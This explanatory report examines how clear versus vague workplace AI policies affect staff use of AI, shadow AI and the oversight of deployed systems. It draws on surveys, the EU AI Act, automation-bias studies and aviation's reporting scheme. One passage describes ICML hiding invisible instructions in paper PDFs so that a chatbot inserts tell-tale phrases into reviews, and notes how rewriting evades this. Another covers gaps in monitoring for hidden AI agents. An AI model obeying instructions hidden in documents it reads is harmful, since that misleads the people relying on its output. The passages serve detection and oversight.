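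An attestation might also bring problems to light, but its form would have to ask questions that allow an awkward answer, such as "Which AI tools did you use for client work last month?" The firm could then check a sample of the answers against its logs. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, as the city comptroller pointed out in a 2026 report (City & State, 2026). The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or simply using more AI, and the total doesn't show how many tools they left out.

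#### Training videos

A training video can play to the end without anyone paying attention, so a completion rate doesn't show whether people understood the policy. A quiz would test their understanding, but people can pass it and go back to their old habits.

A firm could again show the video to half its staff first, then compare how often each half puts restricted documents into unapproved tools and how often each uses AI for tasks the policy allows. Suppose that after the video, restricted uploads fall from 20 to 10 per 100 employees, but the share of staff using AI for permitted tasks also falls, from 60% to 35%. A firm that tracked only uploads would consider the video a success, even though it had deterred a quarter of the staff who saw it from using AI in ways the policy allows. The firm should also measure both again six months later, since the effect may fade.

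Auditors can unintentionally encourage training that exists only to show compliance. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the comptroller's 2025 audit of four New York State agencies criticised their "limited training" on AI. An agency could answer that criticism by buying a training video and reporting a 100% completion rate the following year.

#### "Keep a human in the loop"

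One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked at a bank that requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The phrase can mean that someone reads each output before anyone acts on it, or only that someone could step in. Wright and colleagues found employers who assured applicants that they did "not solely rely" on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt a tool from Local Law 144. A recruiter who glances at each candidate but always follows the score also counts as a human in the loop.

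The first things to check are whether the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree. Someone who must approve 200 AI summaries in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which isn't enough to compare one with a forty-page contract. The firm should also be able to name an occasion when the reviewer rejected an output and the rejection stood. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never rejects anything may have an excellent system or may not be reading the outputs. The section on deployed systems covers whether reviewers catch errors.

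An employer can also test directly whether recruiters are using their own judgement or following a score. It could hide the score for a random half of applications, but still record it, and compare whom recruiters invite to interview. If they invite 45 of the 50 top-ranked applicants when they see the score, and only 20 of a comparable 50 when they don't, then the score is determining many of the decisions, even though a recruiter formally approves each one.

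## What clearer policies change in behaviour

If the consultant's firm replaces "use AI responsibly" with rules that its staff can apply, careful people should use AI more where the firm allows it, and bold people should use it less where the firm doesn't. In the decision model, knowing the limit raised Nadia's AI use from 3 hours a week to 5 and cut Joel's from 10 to 5. Most of the evidence on clearer policies comes from surveys and concerns how much people use AI. Researchers know much less about whether clearer rules stop people from breaking them.

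### Frequent AI use in the Gallup panel

Makridis used Gallup's panel to follow more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026, as the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 10% to 27%. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI that often, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education and for how people rated their workplace. If 26% of employees see a clear strategy, as Gallup reports, that gap implies that about 47% of them use AI frequently, compared with about 20% of everyone else.

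Even if clear strategies caused the whole 27-point gap, they would explain only about a fifth of the 15-point rise in frequent AI use since 2024. In 2024, 15% of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear strategy, and that share has since risen by about 11 points. Multiplying 11 points by the 27-point gap gives about 3 points.

Employees who used AI frequently but saw no clear strategy also reported more burnout than people who rarely or never used it. The table gives that difference in standard deviations, and how much it changed for frequent users who saw a clear strategy. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

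| Who is compared | Extra burnout among frequent users, no clear strategy | Change with a clear strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Different workers | 0.115 (0.024) | −0.074 (0.039) |
| The same worker at different times | 0.047 (0.026) | −0.048 (0.034) |
| The same worker, allowing for trends in the occupation | 0.027 (0.027) | −0.029 (0.035) |
| The same worker around a change of employer | 0.272 (0.126) | −0.234 (0.150) |

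The top row could mislead because driven people may both use AI a lot and burn out more. Makridis therefore added person fixed effects, which compare each worker only with herself in other surveys and so remove the influence of anything constant about her, such as ambition. The estimate of extra burnout fell by more than half and became less statistically certain. Much of the difference in the top row probably comes from the kind of people who use AI frequently.

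The link between a clear strategy and engagement was more robust. Gallup measures engagement with questions such as whether people know what their employer expects of them and whether their opinions count. With person fixed effects, a clear strategy was still associated with higher engagement among frequent users, by 0.064 standard deviations (standard error 0.029). This is equivalent to moving a typical employee from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

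#### People who changed employers

Person fixed effects can't account for things that change at the same time as the strategy. If a new manager arrives, gives everyone more feedback and announces an AI plan, engagement may rise because of the feedback. Makridis therefore also looked at people around the time they changed employer, when their whole organisational setting changed. Gallup's panel doesn't identify employers, so Makridis inferred a move when someone's reported time in the job fell by more than a year between surveys.

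Frequent users who had changed jobs and saw no clear strategy had 0.272 standard deviations more burnout, enough to move a typical employee to about the 61st percentile. A clear strategy appeared to offset most of this, but the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 0.53 standard deviations to a small increase. The estimate is based on only about 3,500 survey responses, and less than a quarter of the responses from job changers reported a clear strategy.

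A new job also brings a new workload, salary and manager, and some people move because they have found a better-run firm. So the job-switcher estimates don't isolate the effect of the strategy either, as Makridis acknowledges. The 27-point gap in frequent use has been tested less thoroughly than the burnout figures, because it compares different people and doesn't track the same person before and after they start to see a clear strategy.

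### What "clear strategy" measures

Gallup asks whether the organisation has communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI into its business practices, and gives productivity as an example of a goal. An employee whose firm explicitly bans AI would probably answer no, even though the rule is clear. Someone whose chief executive wants AI in every department could answer yes, even if the chief executive has never mentioned client data.

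Employees with a college degree were about 10 percentage points more likely than those without one to report a clear strategy, and full-time staff were more likely to do so than part-time staff. Makridis takes this as a sign that reported clarity partly reflects how much communication reaches each person. People who already use AI every day may also pay more attention when their employer announces a plan. That would produce a gap in use between employees who report a clear strategy and those who don't, even if the plan changed nothing.

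A clear strategy is also hard to separate from good management. Employees who reported one were more likely to trust their leaders and feel connected to the organisation, as well as to get regular feedback. Employers with a strategy may also buy better tools. Frequent AI users without a clear strategy were less likely to feel they had the materials and equipment to do their work properly, while those with one were more likely to.

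Among people in Gallup's panel who used AI, 25% of those with a clear strategy used it to identify problems, compared with 15% of the rest, and 15% used it to collaborate with others, compared with 8%. Those with a clear strategy were also less likely to give uses that fitted none of Gallup's categories (8% compared with 14%). Makridis suggests that a strategy steers people towards more standard uses. That would make AI use easier to oversee, but Gallup didn't ask whether any of these uses were allowed.

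Researchers would need at least two questions to separate clarity from encouragement: whether employees know what they may do with AI, and whether their employer wants them to use it. The distinction matters because encouragement alone is associated with much higher use, as it was in Denmark.

### Software teams and DORA's four questions

DORA is a research programme on software teams that recommends a "clear and communicated AI stance". It belongs to Google Cloud (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*), and Google sells AI coding tools. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

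DORA found that AI's benefits for individual effectiveness, organisational performance and software delivery speed were larger in organisations with a clear stance on AI use. AI use was also associated with less friction in people's work in those organisations, although it had little relation to friction overall. DORA also argues that unclear rules make some developers too cautious and others too permissive, but its main findings are about performance, not whether developers followed the rules.

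DORA suggests measuring clarity by asking developers four questions. The table applies them to two imaginary firms. One bans all AI tools and explains the ban to every team. The other urges everyone to experiment but hasn't decided which tools they may use.

| How far the developer agrees that | Clear ban | Enthusiasm without rules |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear which AI tools are allowed | High | Low |
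| The organisation supports experimenting with AI | Low | High |
| Using AI feels mandatory | Low | Probably high |
| The AI policy applies directly to their own work | High | Low |

Both firms would get a middling total, although only one firm's developers know what they may do. Questions about support and pressure are useful, but a company that wants to test its policy's wording should look at the questions on tools and applicability separately. Otherwise its score could rise because managers became keener on AI, even though the rules were still as vague.

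DORA also suggests tracking page views of the policy and the number of questions people ask in public channels. Both measures are ambiguous. Fifty questions in a month might mean that nobody understands the policy or that people finally have somewhere safe to ask. The count is more informative if the firm sorts the questions by the passage they concern, because a sentence that ten people ask about needs rewriting.

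### Unapproved use under clear policies

A survey of British office workers gives evidence against relying on clear policies. Red Eagle Tech's *The AI brain drain* (2026) reports that 33.3% of workers whose employers banned AI had used consumer AI tools for work without their employer's knowledge, compared with 33% where a clear policy enabled AI use and roughly 30% where there was no written policy.

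Red Eagle Tech surveyed only 200 people, through an online panel in February 2026. Of these, 91 (45.5%) had a clear enabling policy and 82 (41%) had no written rules. That leaves 27 people in all other situations, including bans, so the 33.3% figure for bans represents at most nine people. With so few respondents, the true share under a ban could be anywhere from about 19% to 52%, and the survey could easily have missed a one-third drop in unapproved use under a ban.

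The company develops custom software, including AI tools, and concludes from the survey that ready-made AI subscriptions can't connect to the systems people use. It also infers that the 70% who had no policy and didn't use AI secretly were conscientious workers who avoided AI altogether, but the question was about use without the employer's knowledge, so the 70% also includes anyone who used ChatGPT openly. PagerDuty (2026) reports a very different UK figure, with 63% using tools they believed company policy didn't allow, partly because it surveyed office professionals at large companies.

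Still, Red Eagle Tech's finding fits the University of Melbourne and KPMG's much larger global survey, in which employees who knew of a ban reported the most rule-breaking.

#### When the approved tool is late

People sometimes break a clear rule because the approved alternative hasn't arrived. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found that delays in supplying approved tools kept informal use going. Some organisations tolerated it until those tools were available. One participant said, "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version".

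At that organisation, a written rule forbids the tool an employee uses, and her managers know she uses it. Elsewhere in the study, executives were enthusiastic about AI, which signalled that experimenting was fine even where the formal rules had fallen behind. Software suppliers also turned on AI features in products that staff already used, so some people could try them without choosing to install an AI tool. Better-worded rules would help little in these cases unless managers also supplied the tools and behaved as if the rules applied.

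#### Journals with and without a policy

In a study of 5.2 million academic journal papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, He and Bu estimated how much AI-written text the papers contained. After 2023, the amount grew at about the same rate in journals with an AI policy as in those without one, and this was true in every broad field of research.

This is weaker evidence against clear policies than it sounds. Almost all the policies allowed AI use as long as authors disclosed it, so they gave authors little reason to use less. The 27 journals that banned AI were too few to analyse separately. The estimates also don't separate polishing from ghostwriting, so they can't show whether rules that allow only polishing are effective.

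The groups were also less distinct than their labels. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure, and most of them had no policy before. That number is equal to about half of the 1,529 journals that He and Bu had classed as having no policy. Some of the journals may have changed their rules while the study's papers were still being published.

### Reviewers who broke a rule they had accepted

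For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set two clear policies on reviewers' use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One banned them entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to help understand papers and polish their reviews.

Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and ICML told each of them which one applied to all the papers they reviewed. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban on AI use. Some pressure remained, because authors who wanted their own papers reviewed without AI had to be willing to review without it themselves (ICML, *Intro LLM Policy*).

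The organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would. It told the chatbot to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and copied the chatbot's text, the phrases would usually show that she had used a chatbot. The organisers had a person check every flagged review, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

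They found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having a paper considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues first linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers and corrected this a week later. ICML also removed from the reviewer pool the 51 reviewers (10% of the 506) who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

 

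The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were free to use AI. If half of all reviews fell under the ban, the rate among those would be about 2%. Even that would be a minimum, because news of the hidden instructions spread early in the reviewing period. The instructions also caught mainly reviewers who pasted a whole paper into a chatbot and copied out the answer, so a reviewer who rewrote the chatbot's text could escape detection.

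Vagueness can't explain why the ICML reviewers broke the rule, though a few may have forgotten which policy applied to them. They resemble the people in the decision model who break even a clear rule because they expect to get away with it. The case can't show whether clarity made a difference, because no similar group reviewed under a vague rule such as "use AI responsibly".

The clear rule made enforcement simpler. The organisers said they were judging only whether a reviewer had used a language model after agreeing not to, and not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. Under a vague rule, they would have had to argue over whether the use was responsible in each of the 506 cases.

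### Specific instructions in an experiment

In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) asked people to edit a document. Some received general instructions and others detailed ones. The researchers also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether someone would review the work, which made eight versions. Participants could edit in many ways and to different degrees, so the researchers could measure how well people did the job separately from whether they complied.

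They expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust, and detailed instructions combined with an appeal to good faith to work better. Their main finding was that, in a task where people needed information and guidance, those given specific instructions performed better than those given a vague standard.

This supports telling the consultant to compare every figure in a summary with the original contract, rather than to "check AI output carefully". It is less useful for predicting whether she will stay off her personal account, because the participants were learning to do a task well, whereas obeying a ban on personal accounts means giving up something convenient.

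### What detail costs

Detailed rules can become too long to use. A firm with 10 AI tools, 8 common tasks and 4 levels of confidentiality has 320 combinations to decide. Few people would read a policy that listed them all. Grouping the combinations by the document's confidentiality level could reduce the list to a few lines, but it would also treat some harmless uses as risky.

Splitting the rules between departments makes them seem shorter, but employees then have to put them together. Mehreen and colleagues found this kind of split at US universities. IT offices published guidance on confidential data at 30 of the 31 universities where they had issued AI documents, while academic integrity offices concentrated on penalties, which they mentioned at 17 of 23.

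Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. If each of the firm's 10 tools changes significantly twice a year, the approved list needs an update about every two and a half weeks. DORA warns against never revising a policy, but also against revising it so often that teams can't adapt, which it thinks can be worse than having no policy. It gives no measurements to support that comparison. But if staff take a month to hear about a change, a list updated that often will nearly always include changes they haven't heard about.

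One answer is to describe tools by their properties instead of by name. ICML listed institutional subscriptions, consumer subscriptions whose users had opted out of training, and models that people run themselves. New products can fit these categories without a new rule. ICML admitted that its description was an "oversimplification", and employees would have to check their account settings to apply it.

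Precise rules also leave gaps. A ban on pasting client names, for example, doesn't cover prices. A sentence explaining the rule's purpose would close such gaps, but people would then have to judge what the purpose requires. A firm can limit that judgement to cases the precise rules don't mention.

### One clause rewritten

The consultant's firm could replace "use AI responsibly" with the clause below. It sorts uses into permitted, conditional and prohibited, a grouping DORA also recommends. Its labels already appear on the firm's documents.

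| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Client information must stay in systems that our client contracts cover. |
| What counts as AI | Any tool that writes, summarises or analyses text for you, including AI buttons in other software such as a PDF reader. |
| Allowed without asking | Public documents: any task, in any AI tool. Internal and Confidential documents: spelling, grammar and search, in the firm's chatbot with your work account. |
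| Allowed if you check | Internal and Confidential documents, including contracts: summaries, translation and analysis, in the firm's chatbot with your work account. Compare every name, date and figure with the original before anyone relies on the result. |
| Not allowed | Strictly Confidential documents in any AI tool. Internal or Confidential documents in a personal account or any other AI tool, even with names removed. |
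| What to tell people | If AI wrote or summarised something that a colleague or client will rely on, add a line on what it did and what you checked. You don't need to report spelling, grammar or search. |
| Mistakes | If you break a rule by accident and tell us within a day, you won't get a formal warning. Deliberate breaches may lead to one. |
| Questions | Ask Priya Nair, who replies by the end of the next working day and posts the answer here without your name. Until she replies, do that task without AI. You won't be disciplined for following her answer. |

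The consultant's contract is labelled Confidential, so she can have the firm's chatbot summarise it. She has to compare the names, dates and prices with the original and tell her manager what the chatbot did. She doesn't have to guess what "responsibly" means or ask anyone before she starts. Her bolder colleague can no longer persuade himself that it's acceptable to use his personal account if he deletes the client's name.

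### Which parts have evidence behind them

The evidence that people will understand a rule is strongest for prohibitions. Freelancers read "no AI use" much more accurately than "minor tasks", and the rules at all 20 Australian universities in Poudyal's study led to the same answer when an assignment banned AI. ICML's experience shows that understanding a ban doesn't guarantee obeying it. The firm would also need to check its logs for personal accounts and make sure its own chatbot is good enough that people want to use it.

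AI use was clearly permitted in none of the 300 combinations of a case and a university in Poudyal's results, even though many of the universities encouraged students to learn to use AI. It was clearly prohibited in 40%, a potential breach in 32% and permitted with conditions in 9%, while 19% had no answer. A larger number of cautious people would probably use AI if a policy named things they could do without asking. But the surveys from Denmark and from Gallup mix permission with encouragement, so they can't show how much a written list would achieve alone.

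For the conditional uses, the evidence is stronger for the checking instructions than for sorting tasks. Boussalis and colleagues found that specific instructions helped people do an unfamiliar task better. Naming tasks should reduce the disagreements that freelancers and clients had over "minor" work, but no study has compared the two kinds of wording.

The disclosure line draws on interviews by Mehreen and colleagues. Several students found a written disclosure easier than marking AI text or submitting a whole chat history. Some teachers thought a bare statement that a student had used AI was too little to judge by, and one said, "it's just not enough to say I use the tool". The clause therefore covers both what AI did and what the employee checked. The threshold is a guess. An employee may still hide AI use under this clause, because it doesn't stop colleagues from thinking less of her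 for it.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of having a named person answer questions by a deadline. Posting the answers without names addresses the worries of the student who didn't ask her instructor because she was afraid of the answer and of drawing attention to classmates. It should also reduce the work. In a firm of 400 people who each ask one question every two months, Priya would get about 10 questions per working day. At 10 minutes each, they would take her an hour and 40 minutes, or 50 minutes if half the questions repeat ones she has already answered publicly. The promise about mistakes is also untested for AI, although doctors in the United States practised less defensive medicine when states reduced the cost of being sued.

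The firm could test the wording before publishing it. Priya and two managers would agree on the right answers to ten real cases, then twenty employees would answer them using the old policy and twenty others using the new clause. If individual scores typically vary by about 1.5 cases, this test would have a good chance of detecting an average improvement of about 1.4. It would only measure whether employees understand the clause. To see whether they act on it, the firm would have to compare AI use on permitted tasks and in personal accounts before and after the change, ideally by giving the clause to some teams a few months before the others.

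## What clearer policies change in the oversight of deployed systems

Oversight is the ability to know which AI systems are in use, check what they do, and correct or stop them. If Priya Nair's clause works as the firm hopes, most staff will move their contract summaries from private accounts to the firm's own chatbot. The firm can then check how the chatbot performs and withdraw it if it goes wrong, which it couldn't do with private accounts.

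Oversight of deployed systems usually takes five steps. Someone lists the systems, the systems keep logs, people review the output, staff report problems, and managers correct or stop the system. A gap in an early step affects all the later ones, because people can't review the output of a chatbot that isn't on the list.

### A vague warning and what the logs show

In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 staff, 400 people use an approved chatbot that keeps logs, and another 200 use AI through private accounts. The director emails everyone that "inappropriate use of AI will be taken seriously" but doesn't explain what is inappropriate. Of the 400 people on the approved chatbot, 75 stop using AI and 75 move to private accounts.

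| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using the logged chatbot | 400 | 250 | −37.5% |
| Staff using private accounts | 200 | 275 | +37.5% |
| All AI users | 600 | 525 | −12.5% |
| Share of AI users the organisation can see | 67% | 48% | −19 points |

AI use has fallen by an eighth and hidden use has grown by more than a third, but the director has only the logs, so he thinks AI use has fallen by more than a third. The logs would look the same whether the 150 people who no longer appear in them had all stopped using AI or had all moved to private accounts. The organisation could therefore be seeing anywhere from 42% to 56% of its AI users.

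Mistakes follow the same pattern. If 2 in every 100 users make a serious mistake each month, the total falls from 12 to 10.5. Mistakes in the logged chatbot fall from 8 to 5, which looks like a success, but hidden mistakes rise from 4 to 5.5. The real result is probably worse, because the people who stop using AI are likely to be the careful ones.

A clear policy could undo some of this. If written permission brought back 40 of the 75 people who had stopped, and 100 of the 275 private users moved to the approved chatbot, the organisation could see the AI use of 390 of 565 users, or 69%. That is only slightly better than before the warning, because 175 people would still use their own accounts. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many staff stop using AI and how many hide their use after a real warning.

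### Listing the systems in use

Staff may leave a tool off an institution's list of AI systems because they don't know that it counts as AI. A definition that covers features such as the AI button in a PDF reader fixes that, and a rule requiring teams to register tools before using them makes clear whom to inform. But staff who are hiding their use of a chatbot from a manager won't register it.

US federal agencies are legally required to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the inventories can still be poor. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that only 5 gave comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete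 or inaccurate entries. Some left out required details, such as how far a project had progressed, and two agencies listed things that were not AI.

The Small Business Administration complied with the inventory law years late. According to FedScoop, it had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, so some of its staff knew about systems that the public inventory didn't show. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had paused or decommissioned each of the 21 uses or had never deployed it.

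Like New York City's record list, the higher federal total could reflect more AI use or fuller reporting. Start dates for newly listed uses would help distinguish the two. For example, a tool first listed in 2025 but in use since 2021 was missing from the earlier lists.

An organisation can also estimate how many AI tools its list misses by making a second list in a different way. Suppose purchase records show 60 AI tools and staff report 40 in an anonymous survey, with 24 tools on both lists. The survey found 24 of the 60 purchased tools, or 40%. If its 40 tools are also 40% of all the tools, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 76, so about 24 are still unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

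The estimate is too low if staff won't mention the tools that are missing from the purchase records, as is likely with private accounts. It is still a better starting point for the organisation than a single list, which doesn't show what is missing from it.

### What logs and monitoring miss

Logs record who used a tool and when, and often what they typed. If a client finds a wrong price in a report, the firm can check whether the chatbot or a person introduced it. The firm has no such record if an employee used a private account. Only one of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reported no shadow AI, which it credited to early and comprehensive blocking. The researchers found no major incidents but warn that missing records would make it harder to audit these organisations or, after a failure, reconstruct what happened.

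Security teams can look for unapproved tools themselves, but AI agents make this harder. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, often on the employee's own computer and with her access rights. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why each common method of monitoring has gaps:

| What a security team checks | What it can find | What it misses |
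|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Which program made the connection, laptops outside the company network, and models that run entirely on the laptop |
| Installed software | Commercial AI products | A short script that an employee wrote or an AI tool generated |
| Behaviour of programs | Programs that contact an outside service and run commands | The difference between an agent and an ordinary program, such as a software installer, that does the same |

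Combining these clues works better. Canale and Soulis built a detector that also identifies which outside service a program contacts, and it found all 12 of their artificial agents in most runs. But when an agent ran only now and then, a scan caught it about one time in three. They tested the detector on a single workstation, so these results show where the gaps are but not how often a company would miss an agent.

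A clear policy makes records of AI use easier to interpret. If the policy is only "use AI responsibly", a firm learns almost nothing from seeing that a consultant's laptop connected to a popular chatbot. If the policy allows outside AI tools only for public documents, the same connection is a reason to ask her what she uploaded. A clearer policy doesn't extend monitoring to her own phone.

#### The advice from the UK's cyber security agency

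The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed shadow AI in a blog post on 7 September 2026. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". The NCSC advises them to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it, talk openly with staff about the tools they want, and set clear guardrails. It also warns that an attacker who takes over an AI agent could gain the agent's data and privileges.

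The NCSC expects that staff will keep adopting new tools where security policies "cannot meet business needs", according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* also lists unclear or overly restrictive policies among the causes of shadow AI. The NCSC explicitly did not ask people to stop using AI, although ITPro's headline describes the advice as a call for a crackdown.

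This is expert advice, and the NCSC doesn't estimate how much shadow AI a clearer policy would remove. It has held much the same view about unapproved software in general for years. Simon B (2023) wrote in the NCSC blog post *Spotlight on shadow IT* that technical controls were only part of the solution and that staff needed to be able to say when a policy was getting in their way.

### Breaches that involve shadow AI

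Estimates of what hidden AI use costs usually come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. The newest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The table compares it with the previous edition, using figures from Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The fourth row is calculated from the three above it.

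| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Share involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63m | $5.39m |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44m | $4.99m |
| Implied average cost of the other breaches | $4.39m | $4.69m |
| Organisations with a finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
| Organisations that regularly audit for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |

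On these figures, a breach involving shadow AI cost about $700,000 more than other breaches in the 2026 edition, up from about $240,000 the year before. This assumes that the percentages in the top row describe the same breaches as the costs, which isn't certain because Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls the 43% a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery calls it a share of the sample.

IBM wrote in 2025 that shadow AI and a lack of governance were "driving up breach costs". The study can't establish this, because organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also hold more valuable data or have weaker security in general. In the 2025 edition, attackers obtained customers' personal data in 65% of the breaches involving shadow AI and 53% of all breaches, according to IBM's *What data leaders need to know*. Shadow AI could have caused this difference, or it could be more common in businesses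 with many customers.

Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. The sample wasn't random, and IBM sells security products. Part of the rise from 20% to 43% may come from investigators starting to look for AI after a breach.

The policy figures weakly support the same conclusion as the invented example. Fewer organisations had a finished policy in 2026, and the share with one still in development rose from 22% to 33%. Each edition covers different organisations, so this doesn't mean any of them abandoned a policy. Only 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, so many of the others may have learned about their unapproved AI from the breach.

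### What EU law requires of organisations that use high-risk AI

For some systems, the European Union has made parts of oversight compulsory. Its AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what their deployers must do:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
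- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, to the extent that the deployer controls them, for at least six months
- suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator if it may present a serious enough risk even when they follow the instructions
- report serious incidents immediately
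- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says the evidence of oversight is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened. An organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees a system.

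Hidden use prevents an employer from meeting any of these duties. If a recruiter ranks applicants in her private chatbot account, her employer doesn't control the logs, hasn't assigned anyone to oversee the ranking and can't suspend it. A clear internal rule against this gives the employer a chance to meet its duties, though the employer still has to find out whether recruiters follow the rule.

The duties in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers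 of systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation softened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. A training video might count as such a measure even if staff learned nothing from it.

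Most everyday chatbot use, including the consultant's contract summary, isn't high-risk under the Act, so her firm has to decide for itself how to oversee that use.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a summary has no reason to check it for a chatbot's mistakes. The disclosure line in the firm's new clause gives him a reason to check, at least when people include it, but experiments suggest that he will still miss many of the mistakes.

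Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked. Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

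Training in how to use AI may not solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% overall, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, the gap on those cases was more than 20 points.

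These doctors and radiologists were making their own decisions with AI advice, which isn't quite the same as reviewing a colleague's draft. Errors in a contract summary should also be easier to catch, because a reviewer who opens the contract can look up the right answer, while a radiologist has to judge it.

A person also doesn't always add much to an AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination helped when the person was better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

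AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, so reviewers now have fewer errors to find, which may make each one easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

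A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, then removing any the reviewers miss. If a reviewer finds 26 of 40 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 65%, although her true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The planted errors should be as rare as real ones, since a reviewer who expects several in every draft will read more carefully than usual.

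A clearer policy can bring more AI use under review, but reviewers will still miss some errors. Suppose a reviewer in the invented organisation reads everything that staff draft in the logged chatbot and finds 65% of the errors, and that users of private accounts make errors at the same rate. She would have caught 43% of all AI errors before the director's warning and 31% after it. If a clear policy brought every user into the logged chatbot, she would still catch only 65%.

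### Incident reports and aviation's protected scheme

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person who made it may be the only one who can report it. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to set clear boundaries and make it safe for people to be open about AI. For half a century, aviation has had a formal way of making openness safe.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but their warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

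The Aviation Safety Reporting System works in much the same way today. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, and send back a dated slip that proves she reported. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, she can show the slip and avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if:

- she reported within ten days
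- the breach was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years

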